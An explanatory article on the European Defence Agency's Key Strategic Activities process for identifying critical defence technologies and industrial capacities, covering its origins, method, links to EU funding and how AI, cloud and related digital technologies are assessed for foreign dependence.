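# The European Defence Agency's Key Strategic Activities and European technological sovereignty in AI

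## What Key Strategic Activities are and why the EU wanted them identified

Key Strategic Activities (KSA) are technologies, skills and manufacturing capacities whose supply from outside the EU could limit Europe's freedom of action in defence. The name also covers the process by which the European Defence Agency (EDA), an EU body, identifies them. The EDA writes an industrial assessment, called a KSA report, on each topic it takes up. By February 2021 it had written 24, on subjects including cyber defence, helicopters, and AI and Big Data. The task dates from November 2016, when EU governments wanted the Union to be able to act militarily without outside help and the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing to fund defence research.

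### The Agency and its powers

The Agency was set up in 2004. In *The future of EU defence*, its chief executive, André Denk (2026), describes its job as practical support for the 27 member states. Its legal basis is Article 42(3) of the Treaty on European Union, reprinted in the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025*. Under that article, the Agency identifies what armed forces need to be able to do, promotes measures to meet those needs, and helps to define a European policy on capabilities and armaments. It also helps the Council, where national ministers meet, judge whether military capabilities are improving. The work on Key Strategic Activities falls under another part of the mandate, which is to help strengthen the defence sector's industrial and technological base.

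Defence ministries control the Agency through its Steering Board. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), each participating state has one representative on the Board, and the Commission has one who does not vote. Defence ministers are in principle to meet as the Board at least twice a year. Most decisions need a qualified majority, but if a government declares that it opposes a decision for important and stated reasons of national policy, the Board does not vote. The matter can then go to the Council, which must decide unanimously, so one government can block a decision. Under the same Decision, the Agency's mission does not affect the states' own competences in defence. The Agency can advise that Europe should keep a certain skill or production line, but it cannot order a ministry to pay for it.

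Governments have been expanding the Agency's role in 2026 without changing that relationship. Kaja Kallas, who heads the Agency as the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, told its annual conference in January that it must "lead, not just facilitate", but that this depended on the member states providing the means, according to the European Defence Agency's *Kallas presses EDA to move from support to leadership in EU defence* (2026). In May ministers agreed to strengthen the Agency in steps over three years, beginning with military experimentation and a centre for joint procurement. The European Defence Agency (2026) listed five lines of action in the plan, none of which gives it authority over a national ministry. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026), ministers endorsed eight areas for joint capability development in November,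 including cruise missiles and a secure defence cloud, and the Agency is to get a larger budget.

### From the Global Strategy to a task for the Agency

The idea behind the KSA is older than 2016. *Appropriate Level of European Strategic Autonomy* (Arteaga, Jermalavicius and colleagues, ICDS, 2016) starts from a July 2013 Commission communication on the defence industry. It quotes the communication's call for "a certain degree of strategic autonomy", so that Europe could decide and act without depending on the capabilities of others. The Commission named security of supply, access to critical technologies and operational sovereignty as crucial to this autonomy.

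Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, made autonomy a general aim of EU foreign policy in June 2016. The Council of the European Union's *A Global Strategy for the European Union's Foreign and Security Policy* (2016) refers to "an appropriate level of ambition and strategic autonomy". Officials soon shortened this to "an appropriate level of strategic autonomy", which recurs in the KSA documents. The strategy contains no measure of what level would be appropriate, so governments with quite different ideas of independence could sign up to it.

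Mogherini's industrial argument was that states need certain military capabilities to act autonomously, and need technological and industrial means to acquire and sustain those capabilities. No member state could afford those means alone, so cooperation had to become normal, although defence policy and spending would remain national prerogatives. The European Defence Agency cites this argument as the starting point of the KSA exercise.

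Cooperation was rare. About 80% of defence investment in Europe was still national, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementation Plan on Security and Defence* (2016). Mogherini presented the plan on 14 November 2016 to set out how to put the strategy into practice. One of its proposals was to identify the KSA, which she defined as "technologies, skills, industrial manufacturing capacities". The work would begin with a pilot case, follow from the military priorities that states were about to revise, and guide investment from EU funds.

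Ministers took up the proposal the same day in softer terms. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on implementing the EU Global Strategy* (2016) asked the Agency for proposals on "refining the link" between capability priorities, research priorities and KSA, with a structured dialogue with industry. It mentioned identifying particular activities only in a parenthesis. The difference matters a little because the conclusions served as the Agency's guidelines for 2017, while Mogherini's plan was only a proposal that ministers welcomed.

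Two weeks later, the European Commission's *European Defence Action Plan* (2016) described an industry weakened by small and divided budgets. Spending on defence research and technology in the 27 states then in the Agency had fallen by 27% between 2006 and 2013. Joint purchases made up 22% of equipment procurement in 2014, against an agreed target of 35%. The Commission proposed a European Defence Fund, with €90 million for a trial of EU-funded research from 2017 to 2019 and an estimated €500 million a year for research after 2020. A separate part of the fund would pool about €5 billion a year, largely from national contributions, to develop and buy equipment jointly.

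The Commission needed a way to choose what a fund of that size would support, but military priorities were for the member states to decide. It therefore expected its initiatives to "benefit from" the Agency's work on capability priorities, research priorities and KSA. This helps explain why the KSA exercise has been concerned with where to direct subsidies, as well as with foreign dependence, from the beginning.

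### An activity, as opposed to a weapon

The European Defence Agency's *New strategic activities identified for assessment* (2021) defines Key Strategic Activities (KSA) as what Europe would need to acquire, maintain or develop to produce the defence equipment it requires, from technological knowledge to industrial manufacturing skills. The Agency calls them "must-have" technologies and industrial abilities.

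Helicopters show why the Agency identifies activities rather than products. An army may own a large fleet of helicopters while Europe is losing the ability to build the next one. The Agency's KSA report on helicopters and tiltrotors (aircraft whose rotors swivel forward for level flight) covers the technologies that Europe should promote if it is to have independent capabilities in this field. Such technologies might involve designing a rotor blade, machining a gearbox to the necessary tolerance, or keeping a team of engineers who have done both before. Any of these can disappear while the existing fleet keeps flying, and an inventory of weapons would not show the loss. If the only European gearbox maker closes, the armed forces may notice nothing for years, until they want a modification or a replacement and find that the one remaining supplier is abroad.

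The European Defence Agency is concerned with areas where dependence on non-EU players could put the EU's freedom of action in defence at risk, so dependence on a foreign supplier does not by itself make an activity key. A gearbox with only one foreign maker might meet that description, but a standard bolt sold by a dozen countries probably would not. The decision therefore depends largely on judging who the supplier is, how many others exist and how long Europe would need to replace them.

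The European Defence Agency's *2024 Long-Term Review* (2024) describes KSA more neutrally, as providing a map of the European defence industry's strengths and weaknesses in selected sectors. This is compatible with calling them "must-have", but that term also implies that somebody should pay to keep or acquire the abilities concerned.

### Domecq's two conditions of autonomy

Jorge Domecq, the Agency's chief executive at the time, gave the clearest account of how industry bears on military independence. Domecq (2019), in *EU strategic autonomy is an opportunity, not a threat*, was answering American and European critics who feared that the project would weaken NATO. He wrote that strategic autonomy presupposes at least two things:

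- The member states' armed forces have the full spectrum of military assets that would let the EU take military action, on its own if necessary.
- No technological or political caveat in non-European hands restricts whether those assets work or how the forces may use them.

Domecq conceded that Europe did not yet meet these conditions. A state can satisfy one while failing the other. For example, a European air force might buy enough helicopters abroad to meet all its requirements, but need the seller's government to approve each transfer of the aircraft to an ally. That is a political caveat. A technological caveat would be mission software that only the foreign manufacturer can alter, so that the air force would have to send a request overseas and wait before it could fit a European radio. A count of aircraft would not reveal either restriction, but either could be decisive in a crisis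 in which the supplier's government disagreed with Europe's aims.

The KSA process serves the second condition most directly. It identifies where European equipment depends on a non-EU supplier and which industrial abilities would reduce that dependence. Whether Europe has enough helicopters is a question for military planners, which the Agency addresses with a different instrument. The two questions are related, since an industry that cannot build helicopters cannot add to the fleet. But even if a KSA report recommended all the right investments in rotor technology, the armed forces could still have the same number of aircraft.

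### Autonomy, sovereignty, supply and self-sufficiency

Strategic autonomy, one of several distinct terms used interchangeably in this debate, is the ability to take military action with partners where possible and alone if necessary. Mogherini saw no contradiction between acting with partners and acting alone, because each state has a single set of forces, which it can use nationally or through the EU, NATO or the United Nations. Strategic autonomy requires not only technology but also troops, money and the political agreement to use them.

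Technological sovereignty, a narrower idea than strategic autonomy, is the ability to develop, use and change key technologies without a foreign government or supplier being able to prevent it. Domecq described something similar when he wrote of states that can "develop, operate, modify and maintain" the capabilities they need. Europe could have full sovereignty over rotor technology and still lack strategic autonomy if its governments could not agree to send the helicopters anywhere. The European Defence Agency links KSA to sovereignty through the Commission's *New Industrial Strategy for Europe* of March 2020, which it reads as supporting the EU's industrial and technological sovereignty, including in space and defence. This link came more than three years after the KSA task, whose founding texts refer to autonomy. It also placed a defence exercise within a much wider industrial policy.

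Security of supply means that parts and materials keep arriving, especially when a crisis makes everyone want them at once. The European Commission gave the example of beryllium, a light metal used in missiles, fighter jets, helicopters and satellites. A European company could own the design of an entire helicopter, have every right to alter it, and still have to stop production because it lacked beryllium. Conversely, a reliable ally might deliver foreign parts for decades but refuse to let anyone modify them. Mogherini and the ministers both listed security of supply separately from KSA in November 2016. Member states were willing to make a political commitment to help one another in a crisis, but the Commission noted that they would not agree to an EU-wide regime. The two subjects overlap in practice, because KSA reports emphasise critical materials where these are relevant.

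The documents of 2016 do not call for Europe to make everything at home, and such self-sufficiency would be hard to reconcile with their insistence on acting with partners. The Global Strategy says that the Union cannot "pull up a drawbridge" and must manage its interdependence with the rest of the world, though the passage concerns threats and trade more than armaments. The word "key" also suggests a more limited aim, since a policy of complete self-sufficiency would not need to pick out particular activities. The Agency's 2021 definition is less careful. It refers to Europe producing for itself the equipment it needs, which a reader could fairly take to mean all of it, and it leaves open how much foreign content a European helicopter may contain.

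### The instruments around KSA

The Agency does not choose KSA topics from a blank sheet. It draws on priorities that member states have already agreed, and it directs the results towards existing sources of money. Four instruments recur in its documents:

- The Capability Development Plan (CDP) is the list of military capability priorities that member states agree through the Agency; the 2023 revision contains 22.
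- The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) sets out the research priorities that states share and divides them into Technology Building Blocks.
- The Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD) compares national defence plans to find places where states could cooperate.
- The European Defence Fund (EDF), which grew out of the Commission's 2016 proposal, uses the EU budget to co-finance multinational defence research and development.

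In the helicopter case, the CDP would record that Europe's forces need better rotorcraft, and OSRA would name the research that might lead to them. CARD could show that several states plan to replace their fleets in the same decade. A KSA report would then examine whether European companies can do the work, which foreign suppliers they would have to rely on, and which EU funds might pay to change that. The Agency suggests that the EDF and national schemes fund the activities it identifies, but neither the Commission nor the ministries are bound by the suggestion.

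## How the Agency selects and assesses an activity

The Agency has used two versions of its method for identifying Key Strategic Activities (KSA). Member states agreed the current version in the Steering Board on 21 October 2020. The method has four steps: choosing topics, drafting reports, consulting ministries and industry, and submitting the finished reports to the Board. The Agency has published who takes part in each step, but its descriptions of the process include no test for deciding whether an activity is key.

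### The first method and its revision

In the first version, the Agency's staff started from an OSRA Technology Building Block and analysed internally which skills, technologies and manufacturing capacities it required. They consulted industry, presented the results to national research and armaments officials, and then took them to the Steering Board. This starting point suited questions about future technology, such as whether European companies could produce a new kind of sensor, but would have been less suited to a shortage of factories for an existing weapon.

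The revised method rests on seven principles, according to the European Defence Agency:

- Member states drive and own the process.
- Topics come from research and capability priorities that the states have already agreed.
- The defence industry takes part.
- The work adds value at EU level.
- It addresses Europe's technological edge.
- It builds up knowledge at EU level step by step.
- The Agency carries out its assessments in cycles.

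Most of these principles concern procedure. Added value and technological edge come closest to being grounds for preferring one topic to another, but the Agency gives no measure for either. They could also conflict with the purpose of the exercise. Europe's freedom of action can depend on an old technology such as artillery shells, which were so scarce by 2023 that the Agency was arranging joint purchases of them. The principles include no rule for weighing freedom of action against technological edge.

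The European Defence Agency now follows a yearly timetable, which it introduced to make the work more structured for those involved. Topics can now come from military capability priorities as well as research priorities, and the Agency also considers the results of CARD. The Steering Board approves the list of topics before the assessments begin, so ministries can influence what the Agency examines as well as respond to its findings.

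### The four steps in the 2021 cycle

To choose topics in the first cycle under the new method, the Agency used the 11 capability priorities that states had approved in 2018, the OSRA building blocks, and the Strategic Context Cases, which guide states in carrying out the capability priorities. It had drawn up 95 detailed research agendas for the building blocks in 2020. It also had the first CARD report, from November 2020, which recommended six areas for joint investment, including soldier systems, defence against drones, and a new main battle tank, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2020* (2021).

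The Agency also consulted industry, then put a list to the Steering Board, which approved ten topics in February 2021. These included soldier systems, defence against drones, precision strike from land vehicles, energy and propulsion for future aircraft, underwater detection, and several digital topics such as 5G and cloud computing.

These topics differ greatly in breadth. The Agency treated quantum technologies, a whole field of research covering sensing, computing and communication, as a single topic, whereas communication within unmanned maritime systems is one function of one class of equipment. The Board had approved the ten topics for assessment of their potential to be considered Key Strategic Activities (KSA), and an assessment might find that only a few skills or production processes within a topic qualified. A topic is therefore not itself a KSA. The Agency's own headline, "new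 strategic activities identified for assessment", blurs this distinction.

The Agency does the drafting. In 2023, its Industry Strategy and EU Policies unit was responsible for determining strategic activities, according to the European Defence Agency's *Sustainable investing*. The unit also handled relations with industry and the defence aspects of EU laws and funding programmes. This makes it easier to connect an industrial weakness with a possible source of money, but it also means that the people judging what is strategic deal regularly with the companies that would benefit.

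In 2021 the drafts were due in June, four months after the Board's decision. At this third step the Agency consults the member states, the national defence industry associations, and the AeroSpace and Defence Industries Association of Europe, which represents the sector in Brussels. Ministries can correct the Agency's understanding of their own industries, and companies can point out suppliers or bottlenecks it has missed.

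In the last step, which was due in September 2021, the Agency finalises the reports, submits them to the Steering Board "for notification" and takes follow-up action. The term suggests that the Board takes note of a report without having to endorse each finding, which would make it easier for governments with competing industries to let it through. The Agency's account of 2022 is less clear. In it, the Board "approved a new set of analysis", which may or may not refer to the ten reports from the previous year. The Agency's account of KSA work in 2021 covers the choice of the ten topics but not the completion of the reports, so it is unclear whether the September deadline was met.

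### What a report contains

A KSA report has two main parts. One is an industrial panorama, a survey of who can do what in a given area of capability or technology. For underwater detection, for example, a useful panorama would cover the makers of sonar components, the companies that combine them into systems and the laboratories that train the engineers. The Agency gives special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises and, where relevant, to critical materials. Smaller firms matter because a single specialist can supply several large contractors that would otherwise appear to be independent European sources.

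The other part is a map of EU funding. It covers the EDF, the European Regional Development Fund, programmes for training and skills, and loans from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. The aim is to propose how Europe could use existing funds to support the activities the report identifies. By 2021 the Agency also ran an online tool called IdentiFunding, which matched defence projects with about 20 sources of EU money, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). The map in a KSA report should also provide a reason to fund one activity before another, which such a tool lacks.

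Both parts go out of date as companies merge, close or change hands and funding rules change. The EIB widened its mandate in May 2024 to finance technologies with both civilian and military uses, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A funding map from 2021 would therefore understate what the bank can now support. The Agency calls its reports "living documents" and accepts that both they and the method may need revision. In November 2023, member states replaced the 11 capability priorities with 22, which removed part of the basis for the Board's 2021 choice of topics.

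### Can outsiders check the result?

The Agency's public summaries give the subjects of some reports and a sentence or two about their aims. They do not list the activities identified as key, the number of suppliers or the severity of any dependence. They also give no threshold, such as a minimum number of European producers or a maximum time for replacing a foreign one. An outsider can therefore follow the procedure but cannot repeat the assessment or compare the ranking of two topics.

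Anyone may ask for an unpublished document under the EU's rules on public access. The Agency received 17 requests in 2021. It granted two in full and five in part, refused five, and did not hold the documents requested in the other five. Three applicants asked it to reconsider, and it upheld its original decision each time. Its grounds for withholding material included defence and military matters and commercial interests. These figures are not specific to KSA reports, but both grounds could plausibly apply to such reports, because a precise list of parts that Europe cannot make would be useful to an adversary and a supplier's production capacity is often a commercial secret.

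There is a good case for this confidentiality, but it makes the role of industry harder to judge. Established suppliers know things the Agency could hardly learn elsewhere, such as which subcontractor is about to close or how long it takes to qualify a new source of a component. They also have a financial interest in the outcome, because a company whose product counts as key has a better argument for subsidy. Industry has a say both when the Agency chooses topics and when it circulates drafts. Companies outside the defence associations have no equivalent place in the published process, which could matter most in fields where much of the expertise is civilian. The attention to smaller firms may correct some of the bias, though small firms already in the defence business are also established suppliers.

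Member states are a check on the companies, but they also have their own interests. Emilio Fajardo, who ran the directorate responsible for KSA until the end of 2023, told the Agency's magazine that the larger countries "have their industries to protect" and can still try to do things alone. A ministry might therefore press for its national champion's product to be described as essential in a report, or resist a finding that a rival's factory is the one worth saving. Such pressure does not make a finding wrong, but without published criteria, a reader cannot tell whether an activity is on the list because Europe would struggle without it or because somebody argued well for it.

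### From a report to a funding call

In 2021 the European Defence Agency wrote that Key Strategic Activities had "very practical implications", because they would inform national investment and could attract money from the European Defence Fund (EDF). In its description of the method, the Agency says only that the activities are "suggested" as targets for national and EU funding. The difference matters because the EDF has a budget of €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, and even a small influence on its calls for proposals could be worth a lot to a particular industry.

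The Agency has a way to exert such influence. It attends the EDF's programme committee as an observer and advises the Commission and member states on the annual work programmes, which set out what the fund will support. In 2023 it also helped the Commission harmonise the texts of the 2024 calls, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). However, the Agency cited the CDP, CARD and OSRA as examples, but not KSA, when it described its advice on matching EDF activities to agreed priorities. Elsewhere in the same account it wrote that the findings of KSA reports "continue to inform investment decisions" at national and EU level, but gave no example.

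Soldier systems illustrate why it would be hard to tell whether a KSA report had shaped an EDF call. The Board selected the topic for a KSA report in February 2021. The EDF's 2022 calls later produced a project on smart textiles for integrated soldier systems, and the Commission entrusted its management to the Agency. This order is consistent with a KSA report having helped to shape the call. But CARD had already recommended soldier systems for joint investment in November 2020, before the KSA assessment began. The EDF and the KSA process both draw on the same agreed priorities, so they would often cover the same subjects even if nobody working on the fund had read a KSA report.

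The claim that KSA reports influence how EU money is spent is plausible, but it rests on the Agency's general assurance. Better evidence would be a call for proposals that cites a KSA report, or one that targets a specific weakness which the report identified and the CDP, OSRA and CARD did not. The Agency's accounts of its KSA and EDF work from 2021 to 2023 describe no such call, though one may exist, since advice given in a committee may never be published.

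National ministries may also do little to act on shared analysis of any kind. The first CARD, in 2020, found a fragmented defence landscape in which few ministries treated multinational development as an essential part of their planning. The second, in 2022, found that states considered the EU's planning tools useful, but that national planning still centred on past shortfalls. A ministry can value a report on who will be able to build underwater sensors in ten years and still spend this year's budget on replacing missing ammunition. For KSA, the focus on past shortfalls matters more than whether states find the tools useful, because the KSA reports are meant to protect abilities whose loss may not show up as a military shortfall for years.

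The 2022 review also listed 41 opportunities for states to develop capabilities jointly and 42 for joint research, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). Ministries can use a KSA report to see which of these would strengthen a vulnerable part of European industry, but they still have to find the money and agree on a project.

### KSA work after 2021

The Agency had produced 24 reports by February 2021, before work began on that year's ten topics. In 2022 the Steering Board approved five more capabilities and technologies. These 15 were only topics for assessment when the Board approved them, so the combined total of 39 is not a count of finished reports.

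The latest cycle the Agency has described ran from 2022 to 2023. The Agency reported that the Board had approved further areas for analysis in that cycle, but did not give their number or subjects. Some or all of them could be the five topics from 2022. The Agency's description of the purpose of KSA work shifted a little over these years. In February 2021 it presented the ten topics as steps towards strategic autonomy, and in its annual report for the same year as steps towards "industrial non-dependence". In 2023 it described KSA work as part of a broader effort to address gaps and shortages in the European defence industrial base (the companies, research bodies and skills that supply Europe's forces).

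The war in Ukraine may explain some of this. Fajardo said in 2023 that the Russian invasion had shifted his directorate's focus from the longer term to immediate needs, as member states hurried to buy equipment already available. The directorate had to divide its attention between an exercise designed to look years ahead and contracts for ammunition and satellite services.

KSA nevertheless kept a formal place in the Agency's plans. In May 2024 defence ministers approved the Long-Term Review, which redefined the Agency's tasks. According to the Agency, KSA, OSRA and the priorities agreed through the CDP were to serve together as a key reference for all EU defence initiatives, including those aimed at industry. Ministers also wanted the Agency more closely involved in defining the EDF work programme, which suggests that they did not think its existing role as an observer and adviser was enough.

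The annual reports from 2020 to 2023 each have an entry on KSA in their account of how the Agency sets priorities, but the corresponding chapters for 2024 and 2025 do not. The 2024 chapter concentrates on CARD and on Priority Implementation Roadmaps, which set out short-, medium- and long-term steps for each capability priority. The 2025 chapter deals with the 22 capability priorities. The Agency reorganised its annual reports around its five new core tasks in the same period, so the missing entry may reflect a change of format and does not show that the KSA process has ended.

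Some of the same work may also continue under other names. In its account of 2025, the European Defence Agency describes a planning system with four phases: setting priorities, preparing business cases, turning them into programmes, and carrying those out. The first phase takes account of trends in industry and technology, and the third involves companies early to check whether they can build what the armed forces want. In 2025 the Agency also identified critical space technologies and measures to reduce their risks, under the EU's space strategy for security and defence. This resembles a KSA assessment of a single sector, although the Agency does not call it one.

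### The Commission's observatory

The Commission has its own instrument with a similar task, an observatory of critical technologies meant to monitor supply chains, gaps and dependence on foreign suppliers. It announced the observatory in an action plan on links between the civil, defence and space industries, published in February 2021, the month the Steering Board approved the ten KSA topics. In a February 2022 roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence, the Commission called for a coordinated European approach to reducing this dependence.

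Both exercises aim to identify where Europe relies on others for technology it cannot safely do without. The Agency starts from priorities that defence ministries have agreed and examines whether industry can meet them. The observatory covers civil industry and space as well as defence, so it is better placed to assess components such as microchips, whose main buyers are not armed forces. It is also part of the institution that draws up the EDF's work programmes, so its findings can inform funding decisions more directly.

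The Agency took part in the work on the action plan in 2021 partly to avoid such duplication, and the Long-Term Review called for it to have enough authority to be "meaningfully involved" in the Commission's growing activities concerning the defence industry. But a formal division of labour would not resolve disagreements about substance. If the observatory considered a foreign dependence tolerable and the Agency disagreed in a KSA report, the Commission would not have to follow the Agency's suggestion when it proposed the next EDF calls.

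## How AI and related digital technologies were placed in the process

### The report on AI and Big Data

The European Defence Agency had written a KSA report on AI and Big Data by February 2021, but only its title and a brief description are public, not its findings. The Agency named AI and Big Data as examples of "strategic enablers" and wrote that its reports explored the challenges the EU should overcome to use their full potential. A strategic enabler is a capability that helps other forces do their work, such as air transport or satellite communication. The Agency's *Key Strategic Activities* page also lists AI and Big Data among the subjects of existing reports. Its *Latest publications* page for October 2024 to January 2026 includes a white paper on AI but no KSA report.

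The Agency's description concerns obstacles to using AI, which could include dependence on foreign chips, but also poor data or a shortage of trained staff. Because the KSA exercise is meant to find risky dependence, the report probably examined suppliers. People outside the ministries and companies that have seen the report don't know which suppliers it examined or how much they worried the Agency.

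The Agency's research priorities hint at the report's scope. Under the first KSA method, staff started from a Technology Building Block. Two of the blocks in the European Defence Agency's *OSRA Technology Building Blocks* have AI and Big Data in their names, one on information processing and the other on decision support. If the report started from these blocks, it may have dealt mainly with turning large amounts of data into information a commander can use.

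Other blocks that matter for AI belong to different expert groups. The information group has tactical cloud infrastructure, and the land group has target recognition. The components group has "system-on-chip" design, which puts several computer functions on one piece of silicon, and a block on the supply chain for critical defence technologies. An assessment that started from the two AI blocks could therefore have covered little about the chips that AI runs on.

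### Cyber defence and the digital topics of 2021

The KSA report on Cyber Defence R&T (research and technology) has a clearer published purpose. It assesses which industrial activities Europe needs to make its armed forces' information and communication systems resilient to cyber threats. The main concern is hostile interference, but this overlaps with foreign supply. An army that cannot inspect or change its foreign software must rely on the supplier to find and fix weaknesses that an attacker might use. The Agency has not published this report's findings either.

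AI was not among the ten topics that the Steering Board chose in February 2021, perhaps because it already had a report. Four of the ten were digital technologies that AI systems use or may come to use:

- Sensor networks for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance collect the images and signals that AI analyses.
- 5G, the mobile network standard, can carry this data between vehicles, drones and headquarters.
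- Military cloud technologies can store the data and provide the computing power to process it.
- Quantum technologies could improve sensors, computing and secure communication, though their connection with present-day AI is looser.

The Board chose all four topics for an industrial assessment, so dependence on foreign suppliers was part of the question from the start. Their selection does not show how dependent Europe was. For instance, 5G equipment and cloud services could both have been listed even if European companies were strong in the first and weak in the second.

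### The Agency's other work on AI

Most of the Agency's public work on AI has taken place outside the KSA process, and most of it concerns whether AI can be trusted to work. An early example is a virtual workshop in September 2020, attended by more than 230 experts from industry and 20 member states. According to Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence*, it belonged to a series supporting several of the Agency's planning tools, including KSA. Participants identified uses that AI was likely to change, such as combining data from several sensors and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. They also discussed what was still needed for wider use and what would make AI trustworthy. The agenda included industrial challenges, but the published account does not mention dependence on foreign suppliers.

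The workshop also discussed how to define AI and divide it into categories. In the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a working group follows the civilian definition in the EU's AI Act and quotes the OECD's. Under that definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This gives engineers and ministries a common vocabulary, but because the definition describes a complete system, it is little help in identifying whether the weak point is a foreign chip, a foreign model or something else.

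The Agency's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence for Defence also deals largely with reliability, judging by the work the Agency has linked to it. The white paper covers two of the plan's topics, trusted AI and the requirements for verifying, validating and certifying AI systems. In November 2025, participants at a meeting on autonomous systems in Tallinn discussed trustworthy AI in line with the plan. The Agency reported that the discussion covered secure, high-quality datasets, standard training methods and robust testing. A proposed second version of the plan is expected to draw partly on the white paper.

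The white paper of May 2025 also deals mostly with reliability, including testing, human operators, ethics and standards, but it contains a substantial passage on sovereignty. That passage uses a framework from the EDF-funded project EICACS that sets out nine characteristics of sovereignty and a list of hazards. Its authors and contributors came from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Leonardo, from research institutions and from some defence ministries. They worked largely as volunteers, and the white paper's recommendations do not bind the member states.

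Three of these hazards concern foreign supply directly. Dependence on foreign technology could let adversaries exploit the supply chain, a single critical supplier could fail, and Europe could lose control over the infrastructure it needs to maintain and operate its military AI. Other hazards, such as poorly trained personnel or badly managed costs, would exist even if every component were European.

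The group considered a ban on every technology that lacks some characteristic of sovereignty too restrictive, provided that other measures can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, a non-European AI component might be acceptable if an independent monitor could detect unintended behaviour. Monitoring could protect against a secretly altered component, as long as the monitor recognised the change. It would not help if the supplier stopped delivering the component, which would require a stockpile or a second source.

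The working group also wanted ways to measure the sovereignty risks of particular AI technologies. It named three widely used software frameworks for building models, Scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and proposed that the Agency maintain a common database of sovereign AI technologies. This database would be close to a KSA assessment of individual software components. It would need careful criteria, because a user's right to keep a copy of software, read the code and change it depends little on the country where the software originated.

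The Agency is also planning a study of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. Its annual report for 2025 does not give the study's scope, so it is unclear whether the study will cover foreign suppliers. The white paper had already recommended a standard way to evaluate such models for military use. The recommended criteria, such as accuracy, robustness and transparency, again mainly concern reliability. In the annual report, the Agency links electronic components to "potential critical dependencies" and says the components group's work includes ensuring access to technology.

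### An illustration: a drone that recognises targets

This example is illustrative and is not an Agency finding. Suppose a European army has a reconnaissance drone with software that picks out armoured vehicles in camera images and marks them for a human operator. A European company assembles the drone, so an inventory would count it as European equipment. The table divides the AI system into seven parts and lists what an outside supplier of each could do.

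| Part | Withhold it? | Alter it? | Switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by refusing new or replacement processors | Yes, before delivery or through an update to their built-in software | Unlikely once they are in the drone, unless they need remote activation |
| Computing power for training | Yes, by refusing to sell or rent it | Yes, if the supplier runs the machines | Yes, if the army rents it |
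| Cloud | Yes, by refusing or ending a contract | Yes, by changing the service | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, by refusing new images | Yes, by mislabelling images before delivery | No, if the army has its own copy |
| Model | Yes, by refusing a licence or an update | Yes, through an update or on the supplier's own servers | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's servers; otherwise usually not |
| Engineers | Yes, by withdrawing them | Yes, in the sense that they could introduce faults | Support would stop, but the drone could still fly |
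| Integration and testing | Yes, by refusing to fit or approve new parts | Yes, by changing how the parts connect | Not for a version already in service, unless it needs the supplier's continuing approval |

The army can reduce several of these risks without replacing the supplier. It can store spare processors, keep its own copy of the model and train it on machines it owns. The contract matters as much as the supplier's nationality, because a foreign model that the army holds and is allowed to modify could be safer than a European one that runs only on its maker's servers.

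The army's exposure also depends on how often the model must be updated. If one model is good enough for a year, the drones already in service could keep working through most kinds of interruption. But according to the white paper, armed forces may need to update a model overnight for a mission the next day, for instance if the enemy has changed its manoeuvres. The army would then need new images, people to label them, computing power, a test of the new version and a way to send it to the drones, all within hours. If a cloud provider suspended its service that evening, the drones could still fly in the morning, but with an outdated model.

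Training data may be harder to replace than the table indicates. The white paper describes military data as scarce and often incomplete, and notes that new environments can make existing datasets obsolete. It suggests generating artificial data or adapting models from other fields, such as civil protection. Both would reduce the need for battlefield images but could create new dependence on the supplier of the simulation software or the maker of the original model.

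Defense Magazine's *Brussels Bets on Digital Sovereignty* also raises the possibility that a law such as the US Cloud Act could compel cloud providers to grant access to the data they hold. In the army's case, that data might reveal where the drone had flown and what it had recorded. According to the magazine, the Agency's DAIDS project addresses such concerns through an EU-wide framework for sharing defence data. The project deals with foreign dependence, but it would not supply the army with processors.

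### How dependent is Europe?

Stoelinga, van Loon and colleagues (2026) found that Europe relies on the United States for advanced military platforms and technologies in several areas, and on China for raw materials, components and the supply chains behind its own production. Their report, *Catching up*, was published in April by two Dutch research institutes, Clingendael and HCSS. They also called dependence on outside suppliers of "digital enablers", which include AI, machine learning and cloud computing for command and control, a recurring concern. The European manufacturer in the drone example might buy American computing services and Chinese electronic parts, which would expose it to both governments.

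By their figures, the United States' share of arms imports by European NATO members rose from 52% in 2015–19 to 64% in 2020–24, and it is above 90% for the Netherlands. However, these percentages do not measure dependence in AI. A drone assembled in Europe would not count as an American arms import even if its processor, cloud service and AI model all came from the United States.

The Agency's public summaries of its KSA work give no percentages for foreign chips, cloud services or models in European defence. A useful figure would have to be narrower than a share of the commercial market. It might be the proportion of military data that a ministry could move to another cloud provider within a month, or the number of European systems that use a processor with only one source.

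Spending figures are easier to find, but they measure only effort. The Agency puts research, development, testing and evaluation at about 16% of the US defence budget and about 4% in the EU. The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) projects that more than 10% of the EDF's budget will go to information superiority, the ability to collect and use information better than an opponent. Given the fund's size, that would be roughly €730 million or more over seven years. The category covers more than AI, and a project in it could still train its models on foreign hardware.

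### Why AI is hard to assess as an industry

An industrial survey suits a field such as helicopters, where the main manufacturers are defence companies and a design stays in service for decades. Many leading AI companies, however, are civilian. The Agency can easily use the defence associations to reach a company that assembles drones, but it may learn less about the cloud provider or the developer of the AI model. An army may be a minor customer for those suppliers and have little power to demand access to the design.

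The Agency's timetable is also slow compared with the technology. In 2021 it planned to take about seven months from choosing topics to finishing the reports. During that time a company could replace its model, change its licence terms or move its service to another data centre. The Agency can revise its "living documents", but occasional revisions would still leave out changes that happen every few weeks. The problem is smaller for chip factories, data centres and teams of experienced engineers, which take years to build. An industrial survey could describe these usefully even if its list of models were out of date.

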